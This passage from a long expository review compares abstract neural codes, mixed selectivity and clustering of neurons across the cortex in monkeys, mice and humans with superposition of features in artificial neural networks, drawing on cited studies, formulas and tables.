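These errors also differ from those Rigotti and colleagues studied, in which the interactions between variables weakened. In the four-condition example, a weaker interaction would raise CCGP. Perhaps the monkeys lost what each task required, which was combinations of objects in the memory task and a consistent signal for context in this one.

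### People who inferred the rule or were told it

Bernardi and colleagues started recording after the monkeys were already experts, so they could not observe the abstract code forming. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (August 2024), Courellis, Minxha and colleagues looked for such a code forming in people. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, an essay by members of the team, they recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas from 17 patients, who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epileptic seizures.

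For each image, the patients learned whether to press the left or right button and whether a correct answer earned 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a hidden context. When the context switched, the correct button changed for every image. After one mistake, a patient who understood this could answer correctly for images that had not yet appeared since the switch.

In sessions where patients managed this, their hippocampal neurons encoded the context, and both context and stimulus had above-chance CCGP. *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes how disordered patterns became an orderly structure as people learned. In a simplified picture of the data, the conditions of each context lie on a plane, and the two planes become parallel.

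Some patients were told the rules instead of having to discover them, and their hippocampal neurons showed a similar structure, so an abstract code does not require long practice. The comparison between successful and unsuccessful sessions provides less evidence about geometry itself, because the successful sessions differed both in having a signal for context and in how that signal was arranged. Without that signal, a person could not have made the inference under any arrangement.

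The researchers found this structure in the hippocampus but not in the amygdala or the frontal areas they recorded. In monkeys, by contrast, both prefrontal areas had an abstract code for context before the image appeared. The monkeys had practised the task for much longer, which may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in species and task details.

Not every kind of context changes how human neurons respond. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), researchers recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while patients learned and recalled stories. They reported that neurons that fire to a particular person did not respond differently when that person appeared in another story. Context in this study meant the story in which the person appeared, whereas in the inference task it determined which answer was correct.

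### New colours under an old rule

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a second experiment with the two monkeys that had learned an XOR rule for colours and shapes. The researchers added pink and khaki to the original blue and green. With each new colour, the same shape led to a reward as with one of the original colours. Blue and its counterpart therefore formed one context, and green and its counterpart formed the other.

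When the new colours first appeared, prefrontal neurons that distinguished the contexts in the old pair showed no significant tendency to do so in the new pair (the correlation between their selectivities was −0.15). By the last stage of learning, the correlation had risen to 0.37. A readout trained on one pair of colours also became better at identifying the context from the other pair, although ordinary decoding of context did not change. The neurons carried context information throughout, and learning made them represent it more similarly for the two pairs.

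An expected reward or a planned movement could not explain this result, because the researchers measured the activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. The monkeys also learned to use the new colours faster than they had the old ones, as expected if they were reusing what they knew.

As context became more abstract, shattering dimensionality fell and the neurons became less mixed, responding more selectively to context alone. The researchers suggest that training history may explain why their result differs from that of Bernardi and colleagues, who found abstract variables in populations that remained high-dimensional. Their own monkeys faced a single task structure from the first day.

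*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) argues that the geometry of activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can also reveal which strategy an animal uses, even when animals perform the same task equally well.

### Networks trained on many tasks

Artificial networks can develop the same combination of abstraction and high dimensionality. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as greater than 4 or not. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, only the two used in training were abstract in the last hidden layer. Yet a linear readout could decode all 35, and shattering dimensionality was 0.96.

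Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how the number and type of tasks affect abstraction. They converted five continuous variables into a heavily mixed code, in which each input activated about 4% of the units and the participation ratio was about 190. Linear readouts generalised poorly from this code. Johnston and Fusi then trained a second network on this code to perform several classification tasks at once. Each task divided the space of the five variables in two with a randomly chosen flat boundary.

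Abstraction was measured by training a linear classifier on one half of the space and testing it on the other. In a stricter test, a linear regression had to predict a variable's exact value in the unseen half.

A network trained on one task kept little beyond the answer to that task. Both measures approached their maximum as the number of tasks grew past the number of variables, which was five. The classifier exceeded 90% accuracy with eight tasks, and the regression explained more than 80% of the variance with nine. This is striking because the network was trained only on which side of each boundary an input lay, not on its distance from the boundary.

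This happens because the tasks overlap. The answers to P such tasks about D variables vary mainly along P or D directions, whichever is fewer. With 15 tasks and five variables, the network can perform all the tasks using five shared directions, and training strengthens those directions. The network did not keep the input's tangled arrangement, even though a linear readout of the input could already perform the tasks well.

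Johnston and Fusi then removed the overlap between tasks by cutting the space into a grid and randomly assigning each cell to one of two categories, so the answers to different tasks were only weakly related. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not develop an abstract code for the original variables. However, networks trained on 15 of the earlier tasks plus more than 45 grid tasks remained strongly abstract. They combined a shared abstract structure with a smaller nonlinear component for the grid tasks, much like the lifted square.

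The result held for several kinds of input, including images of chairs and simple shapes, and for networks trained by reinforcement learning, though less reliably. It held only partly when the input code was so folded that linear readouts performed poorly even without having to generalise; the networks passed the classifier test but not the regression test. Johnston and Fusi suggest that a brain or network may first have to expand the dimensionality of its inputs before compressing them into an abstract form.

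For a network with no nonlinearities and two binary variables, Yang and colleagues calculated how abstract a variable becomes by the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νᵢνₜ))/(1 + √(νᵢνₜ))

Here νᵢ is the relative strength of the interaction in the inputs and νₜ is its relative strength in the target outputs. If the targets contain no interaction, the variable becomes perfectly abstract, however mixed the inputs are. If the interaction has the same variance as the variable's own effect in the inputs and a quarter of that effect's variance in the targets, the final score is one third. Practical networks can deviate from this. The score of a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

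### When mixing reduces abstraction

Mixed neurons alone therefore do not show that a population has entangled its variables. Johnston and Fusi note that generalisation can be perfect even if no neuron encodes only one variable. They contrast this with an influential method that disentangles artificial networks by trying to give each variable its own unit. Anyone who looks only for such units will miss variables encoded by combinations of neurons.

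A proponent of the older view can reply that this defence works best for linear mixing. Strongly nonlinear mixing does make variables less abstract. By its formula, the parallelism score falls as the interaction grows, and reaches zero when the interaction is as strong as the variable's own effect. If the interaction is stronger still, the score for matched conditions becomes negative, and a readout trained on one set of conditions is systematically wrong about the other. This happens when colour or shape is decoded from simulated neurons that respond only to XOR.

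Activation functions in artificial networks have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, both the ReLU and a smooth alternative make variables less abstract than they are in the neurons' summed inputs. They found evidence of this in two large trained models, the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities helped linear readouts generalise.

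I think the reply is correct about strong, varied interactions, but a count of nonlinear neurons still doesn't measure entanglement. In the lifted square, all three neurons were nonlinear and CCGP was still 95%. The direction of the interactions matters as well as their strength. Suppose that reward triples the size of each neuron's preference for one context over the other, without changing which context it prefers. Every neuron that responds to context then has an interaction term. But a change of context always moves the population in the same direction, three times as far on rewarded trials as on unrewarded ones, so the parallelism score is 1. If reward has its own effect at right angles to this direction, the four conditions form a flat trapezoid. A readout trained to decode context on rewarded trials can also decode it on unrewarded trials, with more errors because the contexts are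 closer together there. A readout still cannot compute XOR from these four conditions.

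## How common mixed and specialised neurons are across the cortex

The recordings discussed so far came from a few brain areas, and each laboratory used its own task, so the results don't show whether mixed neurons are typical of the cortex. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the neurons within one area fall into distinct functional groups. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated workshop on this question at a 2023 conference. Some participants cited cells in the visual cortex that fire for one direction of motion, and frontal cells that track confidence or reward. Others replied that such cells are exceptions, and that they can look common in single-electrode recordings because the electrode may miss less active neurons nearby that respond to many things.

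### A test for groups of neurons

Earlier sections treated each condition as a point whose coordinates are the firing rates of all the neurons. To look for groups of neurons, researchers instead treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its average responses to the conditions, or its sensitivities to the task variables. Neurons with similar profiles lie close together. A population is categorical if the points form separate clusters and non-categorical if they form one continuous cloud. Kaufman and colleagues call the second kind "category-free". They suggest that neurons in distinct groups may each serve a fixed function, whereas different downstream areas could read a category-free population in different ways.

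A clustering algorithm will divide any cloud of points into clusters, so researchers need to check whether the clusters are better than chance would produce. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues first sorted the neurons into clusters with a standard algorithm. They then calculated a silhouette score, which compares each neuron's average distance to the rest of its cluster with its distance to the nearest neuron outside, and is high when clusters are tight and far apart. Finally, they drew the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real data, clustered those, and repeated this many times. They counted the real population as categorical if its score was significantly higher than the scores of the artificial populations.

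The artificial data need to have the same covariance as the real data. Suppose the neurons in an area vary a lot in their sensitivity to whisker movement and little in anything else. Their profiles form a long, thin cloud, and dividing it into pieces gives a fairly high silhouette score even though the cloud has no gaps. A Gaussian cloud of the same shape gives a similar score, so elongation alone does not count as evidence of clusters. In the mouse's primary visual cortex, several of the apparent clusters also appeared in the artificial data.

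### Rats with and without groups

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) found no groups of neurons with similar response profiles in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. Their test, PAIRS, treats each neuron's profile as a direction and checks whether neighbouring directions are closer together than expected by chance.

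Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while rats combined sensory evidence with what they knew about the current rewards. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the neurons formed stable groups that matched intuitive variables such as confidence, reward size and value. The neurons that send signals to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, came specifically from the value group.

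Hirokawa and colleagues used ePAIRS, a version of the test that allows for elongated clouds. According to Kaufman and colleagues, ePAIRS is more conservative for concluding that groups exist, and PAIRS for concluding that they don't. Each team used the test that made its conclusion harder to reach, so the choice of test is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The teams also studied different areas and used different tasks, and either difference could be responsible.

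Neurons can form clear groups without being specialists. Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021) found clusters of neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats, but they could decode every task variable from every cluster. The neurons in each cluster shared a particular mixture of responses to these variables.

### One task in 43 regions

Posani and colleagues removed some of these differences by comparing many areas during the same task. They used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of labs that train mice in the same way. A mouse sees a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and earns water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. In some blocks of trials the stimulus appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others it appears on the right 80% of the time, so the mouse can also use what it has learned about the block.

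The work appeared as a preprint in November 2024, with 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. *Nature* published it in July 2026, and SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026) gives the total as more than 14,000. In the preprint, a regression predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables: the block, the stimulus's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. Adding up each variable's effect over the trial gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers. The clustering test included only neurons that the regression predicted well enough, and only regions with at least 50 such neurons.

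Three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. The researchers ranked the regions from sensory to cognitive, using a published map of their connections. Clustering was weaker in regions closer to the cognitive end (correlation −0.63). The correlation was almost the same (−0.62) when they replaced the regression profiles with average firing rates in 16 conditions.

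Clusters reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had no significant clusters of their own. Clustering was strong in the pooled somatomotor regions and in a group of regions near the midline, but absent in the pooled prefrontal regions. Across the cortex as a whole, neurons fell clearly into categories. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear blocs from a distance and a mixture of opinions up close.

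The groups in the sensory areas reflect more than sensory input. In the primary visual cortex, the variables that contributed most to the clusters were the block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, and only contrast describes what the mouse sees. Posani and colleagues add that even these clusters were not well separated. According to *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025), distinct functional types are well established in the retina, but several attempts to group neurons in the mouse's visual cortex by their responses to sensory input produced no well-separated clusters.

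A region that fails the test may still contain clusters. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests quickly lose statistical power as the profiles gain dimensions, and 50 neurons are few for an eight-dimensional space. The pooled populations were larger, which may partly explain why clusters appeared in them. Low power could explain the decline from sensory to cognitive regions only if the cognitive regions tended to contribute fewer usable neurons.

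Another experiment did find structure in two higher areas, the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) describes each neuron by its responses to four sequences of two stimuli at four stages of the trial. In both areas, the neurons differed significantly from a single Gaussian cloud on the ePAIRS test. The task may matter, because the wheel task is simple and the mice had often practised it far beyond mastery. Posani and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their study and cite simulations in which complex tasks require groups of neurons but simple tasks do not.

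### How clusters limit dimensionality

If a population consists of k groups and all the neurons in a group respond identically, each group acts as one large neuron. The activity can then have at most k dimensions, however many neurons there are. Real groups are looser than this. Posani and colleagues derived the highest participation ratio to expect from a population with k randomly placed clusters:

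PRₘₐₓ = M × k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

M is the number of conditions, and σ is the spread of the neurons within a cluster relative to the spread of the cluster centres. With 16 conditions and four clusters, the limit on dimensionality is 3.0 if the neurons in each cluster are identical, 4.3 when σ is 0.5, and 7.8 when σ is 1. Differences between neurons in the same cluster can therefore account for much of a population's dimensionality.

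To compare this with the recordings, the researchers combined two values each of stimulus side, contrast, block and whisker movement, giving 16 conditions. Regions with stronger clustering had a lower participation ratio (correlation −0.75). The formula also predicted the measured values well, with a slope of 1.03 ± 0.28 between prediction and measurement.

Regions differed in clustering and also in how many of the 16 conditions they distinguished. The researchers merged any conditions that a classifier could not tell apart, which left between 5 and 16 independent conditions per region, with more in the cognitive regions. The participation ratio followed this number closely (0.81). Sensory areas may therefore have had low dimensionality partly because they carried less information about these four variables, regardless of their neurons' profiles.

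### Unclustered populations can be linear

A lack of groups among the neurons is weak evidence for nonlinear mixed selectivity, though reports of the study often present it as evidence for mixed selectivity. Kaufman and colleagues distinguish the arrangement of the neurons' profiles, which determines whether a population is categorical, from the arrangement of the conditions, which determines what a linear readout can do. The table shows all four combinations of these properties for two binary variables, a and b, in a large population without noise.

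| Neurons in the population | Distinct groups? | Dimensions | Can a linear readout compute XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half fire at rate a, half at rate b | Yes | 2 | No |
| Each adds a and b with its own random weights | No | 2 | No |
| Four groups, each firing in one condition | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Each adds a, b and ab with its own random weights | No | 3 | Yes |

The second population has no groups and almost all its neurons are mixed, but it is no more useful to a linear readout than the first. The third is completely categorical and supports every yes-or-no function. Groups restrict a readout only when there are fewer groups than independent conditions, which is why Kaufman and colleagues consider categories interesting only in that case.

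The test for clusters cannot distinguish the second population from the fourth. The regression that produced the eight-number profiles had no interaction terms, so it could not detect nonlinear mixing. The test also does not count how many variables each neuron responds to. A few points in a Gaussian cloud lie close to an axis, and these represent neurons that respond almost entirely to one variable. The Zuckerman Institute quotes Fusi, a senior author of the study, as saying that specialised neurons exist but "are the exceptions".

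In *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026), the evidence for nonlinear mixing comes instead from shattering dimensionality. For each region, the researchers tested up to 200 random ways of dividing the independent conditions into two equal groups, and measured the share that a linear classifier could decode. The share was about 90% or more in nearly every region, with no difference between sensory and cognitive areas. Posani describes separability as maximal everywhere once one accounts for what each area encodes.

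Because of this qualification, regions with similar scores may not be able to support similar numbers of functions. A region that encodes only the side of the stimulus has two independent conditions and one way to divide them equally, so it would score 100%. A region with six independent conditions has 10 equal divisions, and one with 16 has 6,435.

The researchers also counted a division as decodable if the classifier was correct at least 65% of the time, a threshold that a purely additive population could sometimes reach. For example, a readout that responds whenever a or b is 1 is correct for XOR in three of the four conditions, or 75%. Ordinary training often fails to find this readout, so high scores across many divisions still suggest nonlinear mixing. Bernardi and colleagues tested for nonlinear mixing more directly by comparing their recordings with simulated additive populations.

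### Correlated behaviour

A neuron can also appear mixed because an animal's behaviours are correlated. If a neuron responds only to running, its activity will also be correlated with speed, and with being away from the corners if the mouse tends to rest there. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens in the hippocampus. They recorded neurons in 16 freely exploring mice using calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent signal brightens when a neuron fires. They tested each neuron's activity against 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction, rearing and contact with objects.

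About a quarter of the neurons responded to at least one variable, and 19% of those appeared to respond to several. Accounting for relationships between the variables reduced the number that appeared to respond to several by 41%, from 1,480 to 868.

Most of this reduction came from rules that the researchers had set in advance. For example, freezing is a kind of rest, so the two count as one variable for a neuron associated with both. A neuron that responds to a place near the wall does not also count as a "wall" neuron. These rules are reasonable, but they mainly correct for overlap in the list of variables. The researchers statistically tested 260 pairs of related variables that no rule covered. In 93% of them, the neuron carried information about each variable beyond what the other explained. The 41% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much mixed selectivity would disappear in an experiment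 whose variables overlap less.

After the correction, 11% of the responsive neurons still responded to more than one variable. Simulated neurons with only one true preference would have been misclassified as mixed 4.5% of the time, so such errors cannot account for all of the mixed responses found. Mixed neurons were a small minority, but Pospelov and colleagues note that calcium imaging is slower than electrical recording and tends to reveal less mixing. The choice of statistical method can also raise the count. In the medial entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus, a more flexible model of each cell's responses found many more mixed cells than earlier studies had, according to Kaufman and colleagues.

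This problem affects the wheel task less because the regression considered all eight variables together. If whisker movement explains a neuron's activity, the regression can attribute the activity to that movement rather than to the mouse's choice. But this only works for variables included in the regression, and Posani and colleagues left out paw movements, overall body movement and pupil size because many sessions lacked the data. A neuron that responds only to paw movements could appear to combine choice with wheel speed, since the mouse uses its paws to turn the wheel.

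### Concept cells

An experiment can also miss specialised neurons if it never presents what they respond to. The best-known candidates are concept cells, neurons in the human hippocampus and nearby areas that respond to a particular person or kind of object. They include the neurons mentioned earlier that responded to the same person in different stories. An experiment in which a mouse turns a wheel could not reveal such cells, and the hippocampus was not among the 43 regions.

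In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 15 neurosurgical patients as they looked at 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories. Of 874 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, 121 responded selectively to categories. Only 39 of these responded to a single category, while the other 82 responded to about five on average. The researchers checked whether each apparent neuron in the second group might be several cells recorded as one, but those recordings were as well isolated as the others.

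These numbers depend on the response criterion and the photographs used. A category counted only if it raised a neuron's firing rate at least 1.5 standard deviations above baseline, so a "single-category" neuron may have responded weakly to others. Some of the 39 might also have responded to a second category if the patients had seen more than 50.

To find out what the categories had in common, Cao and colleagues used an image-recognition network to place the photographs on a map of visual features. For 45 of the 82 neurons, the preferred categories lay together in one region of the map. Some neurons responded according to an image's visual features even when those features conflicted with its category. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture of apples in an indoor scene, which lay among the chairs on the map. An experimenter who sorted the responses by category name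 would call such a neuron mixed, although it may respond to a single visual property.

The remaining 37 neurons preferred categories in separate parts of the map, which makes them the closest match to polysemantic artificial neurons. But the map only measures visual similarity, so a neuron that responds to things found in a kitchen might also prefer categories in separate parts of the map, such as kettles and lemons.

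A classifier distinguished the categories better using neurons that responded to several categories than using single-category neurons, even when the researchers used equal numbers of each. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of single-category responses, since a neuron that fires for one category in 50 contributes little to telling the other 49 apart.

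## Superposition compared with nonlinear mixed selectivity

Some neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus respond to several categories of object with no obvious visual link. Interpretability researchers have usually explained artificial neurons of this kind by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Nonlinear mixed selectivity also lets a population do more by having features share neurons, but it spreads a few variables over a large space instead of packing many features into a small one.

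### How features share dimensions

Suppose a layer of m neurons represents n features, and n is larger than m. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction wᵢ in activity space. The layer's activity is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The usual shorthand is h = Wf, where the columns of the matrix W are the directions. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the n directions must overlap.

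A decoder can read feature i by measuring how far the activity extends along wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ over all other features j

The sum on the right is interference. Each of the other features adds its own value multiplied by its overlap with wᵢ, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An absent feature adds nothing, so sparse features interfere much less.

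Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the squared overlap between features. For n features in m dimensions, its average over all pairs is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore at least 0.03. If the overlaps have random signs and 25 other features are present with a value of 1, the interference is about 0.15, which is small compared with the value of 1 that the decoder has to detect. If half of all the features were present, the interference would be about 2, too large for the decoder to detect that value reliably.

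### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The features have opposite directions, so the neuron's activity is h = f₁ − f₂, which can be negative. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features present | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
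|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder fails only when both features are present. They then cancel out, and no decoder could tell this case from the one in which neither is present. The mean squared error for each feature is p², and the feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the share of variance the decoder explains is

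R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 75% when p is 0.2, 89% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01.

Without the ReLU, the best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which explains exactly half the variance of f₁ for any value of p. This is because the second feature acts as noise with the same variance as f₁, and making both features rarer reduces both variances equally. The ReLU helps because the second feature can only lower h, and f₁ is never negative. The decoder can therefore discard negative values without losing information about f₁.

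Instead of sharing the neuron, the network could use it for the first feature alone and always guess the average value, p, for the second. This gives a total squared error of p(1 − p), compared with 2p² for the shared neuron, so sharing is better when p is below one third. When p is 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.0475 to 0.005.

Larger layers have the same limit on purely linear decoding. Shi and colleagues show that if n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear decoder reading them from m dimensions can explain on average at most m/n of each feature's variance, or 10% for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

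### The toy models of 2022 and later theory

Interpretability researchers had speculated about superposition before 2022, and mathematicians working on compressed sensing had long studied how to recover a sparse signal from a few measurements. The current theory started with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to see every feature's direction. Each network was trained to compress its input features into h = Wf and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. The researchers made some features more important by weighting errors on them more heavily.

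In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites, each pair like the two-feature case above. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about +0.31, and a ReLU alone does not remove positive interference. The network can remove it by subtracting a constant before the ReLU, but this also lowers the estimates for features that are present.

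Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures on how a network represents features. An activation function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to align features with neurons, while a shortage of neurons pushes features out of alignment. Their working definition of a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On this definition, polysemantic neurons are a compromise in networks too small to give every feature its own neuron. They hypothesise that real networks roughly simulate much larger, sparser ones, but caution that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

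Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out when sharing is the best use of limited space. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

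In their model, a network has to output the sum of the squares of many independent features, each weighted by its importance, but has fewer neurons than features. The best solution gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the least important ones. Features in between can share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, and is 3 for a bell curve. If a feature is usually 0 but equals +1 or −1 with total probability p, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing helps only when the feature is present less than a third of the time. When p is 0.05, features share dimensions if their importance is between roughly 10% and 100% of the level needed for a full dimension.

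Theorists have since found that the number of dimensions a network needs depends heavily on the decoder. Suppose a network represents n features, at most k of which are present at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that estimates every feature to within a fixed error needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². If the features' directions are suitable, a decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the activity can work with a number proportional to k × log(n/k). For both decoders, the total number of features matters much less than the number present at once, because the dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of n.

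A linear map can succeed here even though linear decoding explained so little variance above, because the two results measure error differently. If a feature is present on one input in a thousand, its variance is about 0.001. An error of 0.1 on every input has a squared size of 0.01, ten times the variance, so R² is about −9. Yet applying a threshold of 0.5 to the same estimates correctly shows whether the feature is present on every input.

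Theorists have also dropped the assumption that features are independent. When features often occur together, their directions can overlap positively so that each helps to reconstruct the other, which means overlap isn't always purely harmful. Another group predicted from a toy model that a network's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treated words and word fragments as the features and examined only the models' final output stage, so it does not establish why the loss falls. These results concern storing features, except for the model of Scherlis and colleagues, whose network computes a sum of squares. Computing new features from stored ones generally takes more resources than storing them.

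### Packing features and spreading variables

The table compares superposition, as in the toy models, with nonlinear mixed selectivity, as in the theory of Fusi and colleagues.

| | Superposition | Nonlinear mixed selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to dimensions | Many features in fewer dimensions | Few variables across more dimensions |
| Encoding | Sum of each feature's separate effect | Includes interactions between variables |
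| How often a feature or variable matters | Each feature is absent from most inputs | Each variable has a value on every trial |
| Usual readout | ReLU, or a search for a sparse solution | Weighted sum with a threshold |
| Success | Small average error in each feature's value | Many groupings of conditions separated |

Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity differ most basically in how they encode features. In the superposition model h = Wf, each neuron's activity is a sum of the separate effects of the features. This is linear mixed selectivity, so a linear readout of the neurons can't compute any function that it couldn't compute from the features directly, however many features each neuron carries.

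Neurons in real artificial networks can depart from this model because each applies a nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 for an image with neither a cat face nor a car front, and 1 for an image with either of them alone. The neuron mixes the two features linearly if its activity is 2 for an image with both, and nonlinearly if its activity is 1. Researchers usually identify polysemantic neurons from the images or passages of text that activate them most. If each example contains only one of the features, researchers cannot tell from the examples which kind of mixing the neuron has.

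Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested additivity in an image-recognition network. They added the network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its activity for a picture of both. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result, and the effect was statistically significant across further examples. However, their measure compared only the directions of the activity patterns, not their sizes, so it could not distinguish adding the responses to the two objects from averaging them. Averaging would be an interaction, because the presence of one object would weaken the response to the other.

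Sparsity matters because superposition works well only if certain combinations of features are rare. In the two-feature case with p = 0.05, both features are present on one input in 400, so the decoder's failure on that combination hardly affects its average error. Neuroscience experiments typically make all four combinations equally common, and the same decoder would then explain none of the variance. Shattering dimensionality would also be as low as possible, because a linear readout could not fully separate any of the three balanced groupings. Two of the groupings require separating "neither" from "both", which produce identical activity. The third requires separating those two conditions from the single-feature conditions, whose activity lies on either side of theirs.

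In the population with neurons a, b and ab, by contrast, a linear readout can separate every grouping of the four conditions. But this population uses three neurons to store two features, a and b, when two neurons would be enough.

The readouts permitted in the two fields are more alike than their names suggest, because a linear readout in neuroscience includes a threshold, whereas a linear decoder in the theory of superposition does not. A neuroscientist would call a unit that responds whenever h is above 0.5 a linear readout, and it detects the first feature as well as the ReLU decoder does. Orhan and Ma measured the loss from averaging using estimators without such a threshold, so their results do not directly apply to sparse features read through a ReLU. Searching for a sparse solution does differ from a neuroscientist's linear readout, because it takes far more computation than a single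 neuron reading the population could perform.

### Neither implies the other

Three small examples separate superposition, nonlinear mixing and polysemantic responses.

| Activity of the neurons | Superposition? | Nonlinear mixing? | Why a neuron responds to more than one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ − f₂ | Yes | No | There are too few dimensions |
| a, b and ab | No | Yes | The third neuron responds to a conjunction |
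| (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2 | No | No | The features' directions lie between the neurons' axes |

The last example is the 45-degree rotation described earlier, which keeps the features' directions at right angles. Scherlis and colleagues draw a rotated pair of directions next to an overlapping pair to show that both arrangements produce polysemantic neurons. Someone recording from one neuron at a time cannot tell which arrangement is responsible. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has more dimensions than it needs.

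No row of the table has both superposition and nonlinear mixing. In the idealised model, the two cannot occur together for a fixed list of features that can vary independently, because h = Wf has no interaction terms. A population can have both only if the model is an approximation or if the two descriptions use different feature lists.

The second possibility is common, because any set of conditions can serve as a list of features. For example, four binary variables make 16 conditions. Each variable might be "on" in half of all trials, but each condition occurs in only one trial in 16, and no two conditions occur together. If each condition is treated as a feature, with its activity pattern as the feature's direction, then h = Wf holds exactly, however nonlinearly the neurons mix the four variables. Eight neurons with broad, varied responses to these conditions therefore have nonlinear mixed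 selectivity for the variables and hold the 16 conditions in superposition.

The two standards of success still differ after this translation. To recover the 16 features, a decoder needs 16 yes/no functions, each picking out one condition from the other 15. The case for nonlinear mixing depends on the tens of thousands of other functions that a linear readout of the same eight neurons can compute.

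Superposition cannot replace nonlinear mixing either. Klindt and colleagues describe a scene with a blue triangle and a red square. If a network only adds the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it gets the same total for this scene as for one with a blue square and a red triangle. Features for conjunctions of colour and shape, such as "blue triangle", are one way to distinguish the scenes. The network can store these features in superposition, but it first needs a nonlinear step to compute them.

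### Do the terms name one thing?

In a footnote to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) write that neuroscientists call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", citing Fusi and colleagues. This is reasonable if mixed selectivity means only that a neuron responds to several things. But Fusi and colleagues value nonlinear mixed selectivity in particular, which a polysemantic neuron may not have.

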